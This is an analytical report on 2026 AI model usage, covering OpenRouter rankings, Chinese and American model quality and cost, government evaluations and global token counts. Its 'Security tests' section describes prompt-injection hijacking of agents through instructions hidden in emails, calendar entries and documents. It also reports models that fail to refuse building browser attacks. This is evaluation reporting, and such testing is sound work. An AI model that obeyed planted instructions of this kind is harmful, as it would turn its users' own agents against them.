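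Older models lose share mainly because existing applications switch to newer models, rather than because new applications replace old ones. Zhang and colleagues tracked 277 applications and found that older models lost share within each one almost as fast as on the whole platform. A new frontier version typically entered an application's ten most used models within a week of launching on OpenRouter.

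Models turn over even faster on Vercel's gateway. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that models there have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. The twelve-week figure for OpenRouter is based on shares of revenue, so the two may not be directly comparable.

Some users do stay with a model. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month they adopted a model and checked how many were still active later. In the groups with the highest retention, which adopted Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40% were still active five months later.

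That result is compatible with a rapid loss of market share. A user who had moved almost all of their work elsewhere still counted as active if they came back even briefly. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical frontier version had lost three quarters of its revenue share after 20 weeks, roughly the same length of time.

No group of users stayed with DeepSeek's models as consistently, but some left and came back. The share of R1's April 2025 users who were active rose again around the third month. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had tried alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work, though the activity data alone don't show why they returned.

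Users can also stay on old versions long after better ones appear. OpenRouter devoted an issue of its newsletter to "version lag" and asked why some people still use Claude Sonnet 4.5. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, found that developers were still using Qwen2.5-72B despite several later Qwen releases. The study's data cover only one point in time, so they can't show how fast users leave.

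Developers switching models must test the new one on their own work and adapt their software. High-volume users recoup that effort sooner, which may be another reason why coding agents change models so often. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with negotiated contracts to switch more slowly, but these companies mostly don't appear in OpenRouter's data.

Demirer and colleagues found some evidence for this on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In mid-2025, about half of the companies buying models there used only one in a given month, and most of the others sent more than 90% of their tokens to a single model. Azure's customers mainly used OpenAI's models at the time, so they had less choice than OpenRouter's.

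Fradkin's data suggest more variety on OpenRouter, where all four popular applications in the study used several models. But some of these applications, such as the coding assistant Cline, let each user choose a model, so their totals can show a mix even if every user sticks to one.

Developers switch models so quickly that the top model in a weekly ranking is a poor guide to what they will use a few months later. In the seven days to 7 December 2026, OpenRouter's top four were two releases of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. None of them was among the leaders in April. The top model, V4.1 Flash 1017, processed 77.8 trillion tokens, 28% fewer than the week before.

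## Tests of the models: quality, cost per task and security

The most-used Chinese models on OpenRouter are usually not their developers' best. In the week of 16-22 November, the top four models all had "Flash" in their names (刘, 2026, *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*). Developers use that name for versions that are cheaper and usually weaker than their strongest models.

The Chinese company Z.ai sells a full model, GLM 5.3, and a cheaper version, GLM 5.3 Flash. In the ranking to 6 September, OpenRouter listed 12.4 trillion tokens for Flash and 3.02 trillion for the full model. Controlled tests, which give every model the same tasks, can show how much quality users give up by choosing the cheaper version and how much they save.

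### Scores on an independent index

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The firm's *AI Trends* lists nine benchmarks in the November 2026 version, which cover coding, office work, physics and how often a model makes up facts.

The free version of Qwen3.6 Plus led OpenRouter's ranking in the record week of April. The model scored 50 on the index, according to *Model matchup* by China AI Map, an unsigned site that copies the scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 53 in February, and GPT-5.4 scored 56.8, according to *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a June copy of the scores by the consultancy MEO Advisors. Developers who chose Qwen that week therefore got a free model 3 to 7 points behind these two American models.

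Stronger Chinese models came out later that month. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best of them within 6 points of GPT-5.5, the leading model at the time.

| Month (index version) | Leading US models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| April (4.0) | GPT-5.5: 60; Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro: 57 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro: 54; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 52; Qwen3.6 Plus: 50 |
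| June (4.1) | Claude Fable 5: 60; Claude Opus 4.8: 56; GPT-5.5: 55 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3: 44; Kimi K2.6: 43; MiMo-V2.5-Pro: 42 |
| September (4.3) | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53; Claude Opus 5: 51 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: at least 42; GLM-5.3 Flash: 42; DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813: 36 |
| November (5.0.1) | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon in the top three places | GLM-5.3: 32; GLM-5.3 Flash: 28 |

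Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 in June, GPT-5.5 dropped from 60 to 55 and Kimi K2.6 from 54 to 43. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the best open-weight model grew from 6 points to 11 in seven weeks, mostly because of the new version. So how close the Chinese models seemed in April depended a good deal on which tests the index included.

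American models were still ahead in November, when Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second and reported that Gemini 4 Neon improved slightly on Google's previous model.

A single score can also hide large differences between two Chinese models. In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) vs. Kimi K3 (Max)*, GLM-5.3 solved 41.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, while Kimi K3 solved 12.6%. Kimi did better on difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, scoring 26.9% to GLM's 17.9%. A company running coding agents would have good reason to prefer GLM.

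Human judges have also preferred the American models. *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article on Z.ai's model from early 2026, gives ratings from an arena where people compare code from two models. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1567 points and GLM-5 had 1449. If these ratings work like chess ratings, judges would choose Claude's code about 66% of the time.

### Why the price of a token isn't the cost of a task

The cost of a finished task depends on how many tokens a model needs, how many of them are cached and how often it fails. If each attempt costs $1 and one in three succeeds, a successful result costs $3 on average, excluding the cost of checking the failures.

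DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini are useful to compare because neither is cheaper for every kind of token. CAISI (2026), the US government centre that used OpenRouter's request counts, compared their costs using the developers' own prices. The last two rows below apply those prices to a hypothetical agentic job with a million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
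|---|---|---|
| Uncached input, per million tokens | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output, per million tokens | $3.48 | $4.50 |
| Cost of the job with no caching | $1.77 | $0.80 |
| Cost of the job with 95% of input cached | $0.136 | $0.154 |

DeepSeek costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini without caching but 12% less with caching, assuming both models use the same number of tokens. If DeepSeek needed a fifth more tokens, GPT-5.4 mini would be cheaper in both cases.

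In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out money spent on failed attempts. The two models had similar overall scores, so the omission probably doesn't change the result much.

Chinese models also differ widely in cost. Artificial Analysis found that running its whole index in September cost $477 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $2,503 with GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's model produced more output tokens per task (89,000 against 71,000), but its tokens were so much cheaper that the total was less than a fifth of GLM's.

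By November, on a new version of the index, GLM-5.3 was generating 119,000 tokens per task and costing $5.01. GLM-5.3 Flash cost $0.58 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*. Flash scores 4 points lower on the index but costs 88% less, which helps explain why its token usage was four times the full model's in September. Flash is also slower, taking an average of 43 minutes per task, compared with 29 for the full model.

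### Whether the most-used models are the best value

Some of the most-used Chinese models were unusually cheap for their quality when they came out. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 might offer more intelligence for its price than any other model. It scored 50 on the index at about $0.028 per task, while models with similar or lower scores cost about ten times as much. By early September it was fourth in OpenRouter's ranking.

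Tunguz compared the most-used models with the best one, Claude Fable 5, in the week of 10 August. Six models processed 80% of the tokens he counted, at an average price of $0.50 per million, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5. He estimates that the six delivered 77% of its performance at 2.5% of its price.

The price difference is more meaningful than the 77% figure. A model with 77% of the points doesn't complete 77% of the work. The percentage also depends on the version of the index. DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 86% of GPT-5.5's score in April and 80% in June. A cheaper model's average score doesn't matter for a task that only the best model can do.

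Chinese developers didn't have the best value at every level of quality either. In September, Artificial Analysis looked for models that no other model beat on both score and cost per task. OpenAI made most of these models, and three other developers made the rest.

Spending on OpenRouter also suggests that customers still spend more on American models for difficult work. According to 刘, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, the most-used model in the week of 16-22 November, ranked sixth in spending on writing code, with 5.2% of the total. Claude models ranked first in spending on most kinds of task.

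### CAISI's evaluations of capability

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. In 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports on a comparison of American and DeepSeek models by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The American models did better on nearly all of the 19 benchmarks, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were more expensive and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

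That evaluation is out of date, since DeepSeek's newer models are better and cheaper. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but about eight months behind the best American models. The results below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
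| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |

To combine the results, CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and the model's chance of success is

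p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance.

Most of that gap comes from the first three benchmarks in the table. DeepSeek's own report, which doesn't include these three, put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It kept PortBench private, which prevents developers from training on the answers but also stops outsiders from checking the result.

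The lag was shorter for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government institute AISI similarly puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap between leading open-weight and closed models was six to ten months through most of 2025.

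In July, the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, but only on hacking. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

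The security firm Irregular has since found further progress. In its tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

CAISI has a stake in the comparison. The government has since renamed it, and NIST's page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among the center's tasks. When NIST published the 2025 evaluation, it quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". But the British results and the Artificial Analysis index also put Chinese models behind, so politics is unlikely to explain why CAISI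 found a gap, though the exact number of months is less certain.

CAISI has also measured how widely people use Chinese models. OpenRouter says that CAISI cited 97.5 million API requests over four weeks as evidence of adoption. That is far below OpenRouter's average of about 16 billion requests per four weeks in the year to November 2026. For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured downloads instead. A month after its release, the model had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age.

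### Security tests

Agents read emails, web pages and files that other people wrote, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. If the agent follows those instructions, the attacker has hijacked it. Hijacking matters more for a model that mostly runs agents than for one that mostly answers questions, and agents send most of the tokens that Chinese models process on OpenRouter.

In 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking than American ones. GLM-5.2 did much better in 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. CAISI then used software that kept generating new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

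GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of the openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack on a web browser. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models.

Part of this difference arises because CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers add for the public, and the Chinese models without any, as they would run on a customer's own computers. An inference provider could add filters to GLM-5.2. For the capability tests, though, CAISI turned the American filters off, so an ordinary customer might get less help with hacking from the American models than their scores suggest. There are good reasons for both choices, but both favour the American models.

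### Where a model runs and where the data go

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers. It warns that Z.ai's service or another provider's could give different results, especially in the security tests.

A model's weights determine most of what it can do and the habits it learned in training, such as censorship. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An American company that runs a model will get its habits too, unless the company retrains it or adds instructions that change its answers.

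The provider controls speed, filters and how long it keeps customers' text. It can also store the weights less precisely to save money, which sometimes makes the answers worse. Speed varies a lot. In two sets of measurements from September, Artificial Analysis recorded GLM-5.3 at 93 and 68 tokens per second. The model used 71,000 output tokens per task in both, but an average task took 10 minutes in one and 14 in the other.

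The provider also determines where a customer's data go. If an American company runs DeepSeek's weights in an American data centre, the prompts go to that company. DeepSeek receives nothing unless the company passes them on, because a model's weights can't send data by themselves. If the customer uses DeepSeek's own API, the prompts go to DeepSeek, which may process or store them in China. On any server, an attacker who hijacks an agent could make it send files elsewhere.

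OpenRouter's ranking combines all of a model's providers, so it doesn't show how many tokens went to Chinese companies. A rough estimate is possible for April. The two Qwen3.6 Plus versions had 6.24 trillion of the 12.96 trillion tokens for Chinese models, and probably only Alibaba ran them. If so, about half of those tokens went to Alibaba, and any that the other Chinese developers served themselves would add to the Chinese companies' share. Alibaba has data centres outside China, so the estimate doesn't show which country the data went to.

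The same method doesn't work for November, because DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash under a licence that lets any company run it. Liao estimates in *China AI System #4* that Chinese open models are used about three times as much abroad as in China, but this doesn't show who runs them either. He argues that customers mostly pay for a reliable service rather than for the weights, which would favour whichever provider runs a model best.

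Users of a stealth model may not know who receives their data. Developers who used Owl Alpha in June had sent it trillions of tokens by the time they learned, at the end of the month, that it came from Meituan.

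## Counts from outside OpenRouter

OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use. In the record week of April 2026, it averaged 3.9 trillion tokens a day. By official figures, AI models in China alone processed 140 trillion a day in March, and Google was processing more than 100 trillion a day by May. A small sample can still be representative, depending on which users OpenRouter misses and which models they prefer.

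### China's official total

Yang reports that Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, announced the 140 trillion figure at a forum in March. China's daily use had been 100 billion tokens in early 2024. Jiang (2026), in *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference*, describes the increase as more than 1,000-fold in just over two years.

China used 140 trillion tokens a day, or 980 trillion a week. OpenRouter's 27 trillion for the April week was 2.8% of that.

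News reports often printed the two figures together. The Manila Times described the 27 trillion tokens used on OpenRouter in a week as "global" usage, then two paragraphs later gave China's usage as 140 trillion a day. The global total can't be 27 trillion a week if China alone used 140 trillion a day, or 980 trillion a week.

The figures also measure different things. The official total covers AI use in China, while OpenRouter's ranking covers one American company's customers worldwide and groups their tokens by the model's developer. If someone in Shanghai chats with Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, the tokens count toward the official total but not the ranking. Tokens from a Texas start-up that runs a DeepSeek model through OpenRouter count only toward the ranking.

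Combining the figures can lead to wrong explanations. The Manila Times quotes Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who points to the spread of AI through Chinese shopping sites, social media and public services. That could well explain the 140 trillion, but it doesn't explain why Chinese models lead on OpenRouter, because those services have little reason to reach Chinese models through it.

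Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, made the same connection in August. Its Korean-language article *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) gives the figure of more than 140 trillion tokens a day, then immediately reports that Chinese models had led US ones on OpenRouter for 13 weeks in a row, which it describes as first place in the world.

The 140 trillion figure was out of date by then. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts the total at more than 500 trillion a day in June. OpenRouter's 46.7 trillion for the last full week of June was about 1.3% of a week's usage at that rate. China's total had grown at least 3.6-fold in three months. That is so fast that some of the increase may come from counting more services.

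ByteDance seems to process most of China's tokens. In April, it disclosed that Doubao was processing more than 120 trillion tokens a day, according to Yang. If that is comparable with the official figure for March, all other companies in China, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, processed only about 20 trillion a day between them. The split is rough, because ByteDance's figure is slightly newer and may include use outside China.

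Yang thinks AI-generated video is the main reason for ByteDance's volume, since one video can take tens of millions of tokens. At 20 million tokens each, six million videos a day would account for all 120 trillion. Yang gives no breakdown, so video's share is unknown. If it is large, China's total is a poor measure of how much text its AI models process and generate.

### Google and OpenAI

American companies usually report their API traffic in tokens per minute. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) puts customers' direct use of Google's models at more than 16 billion tokens a minute, or 23 trillion a day, which is about six times OpenRouter's volume in the April week.

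OpenAI's API had almost as much traffic. Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, puts it at more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or 21.6 trillion a day, in *The next phase of enterprise AI*. OpenAI repeats the figure in a funding announcement that describes growing use of GPT-5.4, so it dates from around spring 2026. Yang puts OpenAI's traffic in October 2025 at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day.

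Together, the two APIs processed about 45 trillion tokens a day in the spring. At that rate, they took about seven hours to process 12.96 trillion tokens, the figure that made headlines for Chinese models in April.

Google's traffic has kept growing, from about 22 billion tokens a minute in July (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) to nearly 32 billion in October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

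Google also uses its models in its own products, such as Search and the Gemini app. Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) reports that Google as a whole was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May, or about 105 trillion a day. Its API was processing 19 billion tokens a minute at the time, roughly a quarter of that total.

The table converts all of these figures to trillions of tokens per day.

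| What the figure covers | Date | Trillions of tokens per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 30 Mar-5 Apr 2026 | 3.9 | The Manila Times |
| OpenRouter | 16-22 Nov 2026 | 30 | Yicai Global |
| All AI use in China | March 2026 | Over 140 | Jiang |
| All AI use in China | June 2026 | Over 500 | TechNode |
| ByteDance's Doubao | April 2026 | Over 120 | Yang |
| Rest of China, including Alibaba | Spring 2026 | About 20, by subtraction | Yang |
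| OpenAI's API | Around spring 2026 | Over 21.6 | Dresser |
| Google's API | First-quarter results, 2026 | Over 23 | Alphabet |
| Google's API | July 2026 | About 32 | Pichai |
| Google's API | October 2026 | Nearly 46 | Rijo |
| All of Google | May 2026 | About 105 | Thurrott |

The conversions assume that traffic runs at the stated rate day and night. If a company quotes its rate for a busy hour, its actual daily total is lower than the figure in the table. Companies also use different tokenizers, so small differences between rows mean little.

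Even so, the figures give a rough upper limit on OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens. In spring 2026, AI use in China, OpenAI's API and all of Google added up to about 267 trillion tokens a day. That total leaves out Anthropic, Microsoft, ChatGPT and others, so OpenRouter's 3.9 trillion a day was at most about 1.5% of the world's tokens. Leaving out ByteDance, in case most of its tokens were for video, raises the limit only to 2.6%.

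OpenRouter has since grown much faster than Google's API, with its weekly volume rising from 17% of Google's in April to 26% in late July and 58% in late October. A Chinese lead on OpenRouter therefore represents much more use now than in April. In the last full week of November, the listed Chinese models processed 166 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, about half of what Google's API handled per week in October.

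### Direct customers and cloud platforms

OpenRouter's 1.5% of the world's AI traffic is a large sample, but its users aren't a random selection. According to Yicai Global, the platform's data leave out usage through developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, companies' own servers, consumer apps and web products.

Large customers have good reason to buy directly from a model's developer. A company that spends $10 million a year on AI would pay OpenRouter about $550,000 in fees, and could probably negotiate a discount by buying directly. Pichai says nearly 500 Google Cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to July, and more than 2,000 enterprises used over 100 billion each. A trillion tokens is nearly 4% of all the tokens OpenRouter handled in the April week.

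In the spring, Google's and OpenAI's APIs processed about 312 trillion tokens a week, while OpenRouter handled roughly 18 trillion for Chinese models and 8 trillion for American ones. Chinese developers also sell direct access to their models, but to match just those two APIs, they would have needed another 294 trillion tokens a week from customers outside China, about 16 times their OpenRouter volume.

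That is very unlikely, although nobody can rule it out from published figures. So the ranking probably had the wrong order for all API use outside China, even if it was right about OpenRouter.

The comparison is less certain for November, because Chinese models' tokens on OpenRouter have grown about ninefold since then and OpenAI's figure is more than six months old. But Google's API alone was processing almost twice as many tokens in October as the listed Chinese models did on OpenRouter in their best week.

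OpenRouter's data also misses a large amount of traffic on cloud platforms. Microsoft processed more than 500 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, according to Yang, about four times what OpenRouter handled in the year to November 2025. Companies on Microsoft's Azure cloud mainly used OpenAI's models at the time. Cloud companies can also host Chinese open-weight models, so not all of the missing traffic went to American models, but in 2025 most of it probably did.

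Figures for business customers also favour American developers. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* claims more than two million businesses as users, and Dresser says enterprises provide more than 40% of the company's revenue. According to Pichai, nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, use Gemini Enterprise.

The companies reported these numbers themselves, and a business can count as a customer when only one team uses the product. That business may also use Chinese models. But Anthropic's revenue alone is many times what all of OpenRouter's customers spend, which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese lead in business spending outside China. In the few records that cover both countries' models, such as Vercel's, most of the money also goes to American developers.

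### Coding subscriptions

Many developers pay a monthly fee for a coding agent instead of paying for tokens through an API. This affects the ranking a lot, because coding agents are the main source of tokens on OpenRouter.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had 3 million weekly users when Dresser wrote. An agent can easily use 6 million tokens on a job that takes 100 calls. If each user ran one such job a week, they would use 18 trillion tokens, about as many as all Chinese models processed on OpenRouter in the April week. Many users probably run more than one.

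Codex has also grown quickly. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which analysed usage data for personal accounts, company accounts and OpenAI's own staff. Growth was fastest among people who weren't software developers. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week.

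The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours also rose nearly tenfold. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI employs or paid the study's researchers, and its staff are not typical users, but the growth is too large to leave the general trend in doubt.

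OpenRouter's data doesn't include work that people do through a Codex subscription. It also leaves out usage through any coding subscriptions that Chinese companies sell, so the size of the bias is unknown. But a programmer who likes an American model enough to subscribe may use OpenRouter mainly to try other models or run cheaper jobs, and would then look like a user of Chinese models in OpenRouter's data.

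### Consumer apps

Far more people use AI through an app than through an API. OpenRouter had more than 10 million users in August, including companies. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in the spring, according to OpenAI. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier.

Chat uses few tokens per person, but the total is still large. On OpenRouter, the average request from a key with human-like usage takes about 3,500 tokens. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users sent ten messages of that size a week, they would use about 32 trillion tokens, more than OpenRouter's total for the April week.

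ChatGPT and Gemini receive most of the prompts Americans send to AI assistants. Rijo cites figures from Comscore, a firm that measures online audiences, on prompts sent to seven assistants in June. ChatGPT received 50% and Gemini 30%, compared with 70% and 17% in January. The other five assistants, including Anthropic's Claude, shared the remaining 20%.

Comscore didn't disclose how many people it tracked or a margin of error, and a Chinese assistant outside the seven wouldn't appear in its figures. Still, the contrast is large with OpenRouter, where US companies were reportedly sending between 46% and 63% of their tokens to Chinese models around the same time. American companies that run agents through OpenRouter choose different models from Americans who use chat assistants.

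### Services in China and private servers

Counting AI use inside China would raise Chinese models' share, because the main American developers don't offer their services there. Chinese models presumably processed almost all of the country's 500 trillion tokens a day in June.

A worldwide count might therefore put Chinese models ahead in tokens, but for reasons that have little to do with OpenRouter. Google as a whole and OpenAI's API together processed about 127 trillion tokens a day in the spring. For the American total to match China's in June, ChatGPT, Anthropic, Microsoft and the rest of the American industry would have had to process more than 370 trillion a day. That is possible, and the two countries' figures may not count the same things. The Chinese total also depends heavily on one company and perhaps on video.

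OpenRouter also doesn't count the use of models that run on a company's or a person's own machines. This uncounted use is mainly of open-weight models, since customers can't normally download closed ones. Yang describes private installations spreading quickly through Chinese insurance, manufacturing and government, and attributes this to open-source licences, smaller models that need less hardware, and better support for Chinese chips.

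Small models are especially hard to count. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, criticises the finding in OpenRouter's 2025 study that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share. Such models can run on a laptop or a home graphics card, so people who use them for translation or summaries may never send a request to a hosting service. A decline on OpenRouter could mean that users had started running small models on their own computers instead.

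The article gives no figures for this hidden use, and it promotes Mozilla.ai's own tool for tracking it. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that Chinese models benefit most, since Google, OpenAI and Meta also release models that people can run at home.

### Downloads

Downloads give some idea of the demand for models that people run themselves. According to Xinhua, Wang Weiming, chief engineer at China's industry ministry, said in July that Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide. Pichai says Gemma, Google's family of small open-weight models, has been downloaded more than 900 million times, including over 300 million downloads of Gemma 4 since its release in April.

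The Chinese figure is about 11 times as large as Gemma's, but it covers every Chinese developer, while Gemma is one model family from one American company. A fair comparison would also count Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Nvidia's Nemotron and other American models. The numbers are consistent with a Chinese lead among open-weight models but don't prove it.

Downloads also don't measure use. Someone can download a model and never run it, while an inference provider can download it once and serve thousands of customers. Automated systems can inflate the count. If a company's test software fetches a fresh copy of a model 100 times a day, it adds 36,500 downloads a year. Because closed models like Claude and Gemini can't be downloaded, download counts can't show whether open-weight models are gaining on them.

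### Models used in scientific papers

Counts of scientific papers don't depend on tokens, because each paper counts once however much text its models process. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21.3 million articles for the names of AI models.

Dunivin trained software to check whether a name referred to an AI model, since "Gemini" can also be a constellation, and whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it as background. The second check agreed with the training labels 89% of the time. Another filter removed statements in which researchers disclosed using AI to write or edit the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 in which AI models were tools or objects of the research.

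About 40% of the papers used only one family of models, such as GPT or Qwen. These papers are the best evidence of preference, because the researchers chose one family over the others. Papers that used several families often compared them, so they included models that the researchers wouldn't choose for their own work.

| Model family | Developer's country | Share of single-family papers, 2026 | Share of multi-family papers, 2026 |
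|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed models) | US | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | China | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | US | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | US | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | US | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | China | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | US | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | France | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS | US | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | China | 0.1% | 4.8% |

Of the 2026 papers that used a single model family, 44.0% used an open-weight one, and Chinese models made up 60.5% of that open-weight use. Chinese models also dominate open-weight traffic in OpenRouter's ranking.

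American models led overall in single-family papers by roughly 2.5 to 1 in the first half of 2026, although Chinese models were ahead on OpenRouter in most weeks from February. The American families in the table appeared in about 66% of these papers, and Chinese open-weight models appeared in about 27% (60.5% of 44.0%).

Part of the difference may be due to a delay, since researchers choose a model months before a paper appears and papers from early 2026 often reflect choices made in 2025. The trend favours Chinese models, as GPT's share of papers that used a single model family fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, and Llama's has been falling since 2025.

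Researchers' choice of model varies greatly with their location. Dunivin grouped papers by the institutions and names of their first and last authors, then estimated each group's model choices in 2026 if all groups worked in the same mix of fields. The estimated chance of using a Chinese open-weight model was 37.1% for researchers at Chinese institutions and 9.2% for papers with no apparent link to China. For other open-weight models, the chances were 15.0% and 18.5%.

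Outside China, researchers in the study were about twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese open-weight model as a Chinese one. The Chinese lead among open-weight models in science comes largely from researchers in China. On OpenRouter, by contrast, US companies seem to use Chinese models about as much as other customers do.

The 9.2% is probably too low, though. Dunivin could include a paper in this analysis only if a database listed a country for its first or last author. That was true of 77% of single-family papers overall but only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026. Many of the missing papers may come from China, but some surely don't.

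Scientists also prefer different Chinese models than OpenRouter's customers do. Among papers with only one model family, Qwen appeared in seven times as many as DeepSeek, but DeepSeek had the two most-used models on OpenRouter in November. One likely reason is that Qwen offers many small models that a university lab can run and retrain on its own computers, while OpenRouter's customers want a cheap hosted model for agents.

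## Company reports and what people conclude from the ranking

A few companies outside China have described moving work to Chinese models. Most of these accounts come from chief executives, but they include details that token counts lack, such as what the work was, which model did it before and how much the company saved.

### Companies that switched and one that refused

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, sells AI assistants that manage email and calendars. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, says in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Lindy was spending more on Anthropic than on payroll for its more than two dozen employees. In June 2026, Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek-V4, which Crivello calls "10x cheaper". NPR reports that the move had saved millions of dollars by mid-July, but Quartz reports that Crivello expected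 to save millions within months, which is more plausible for a company of Lindy's size.

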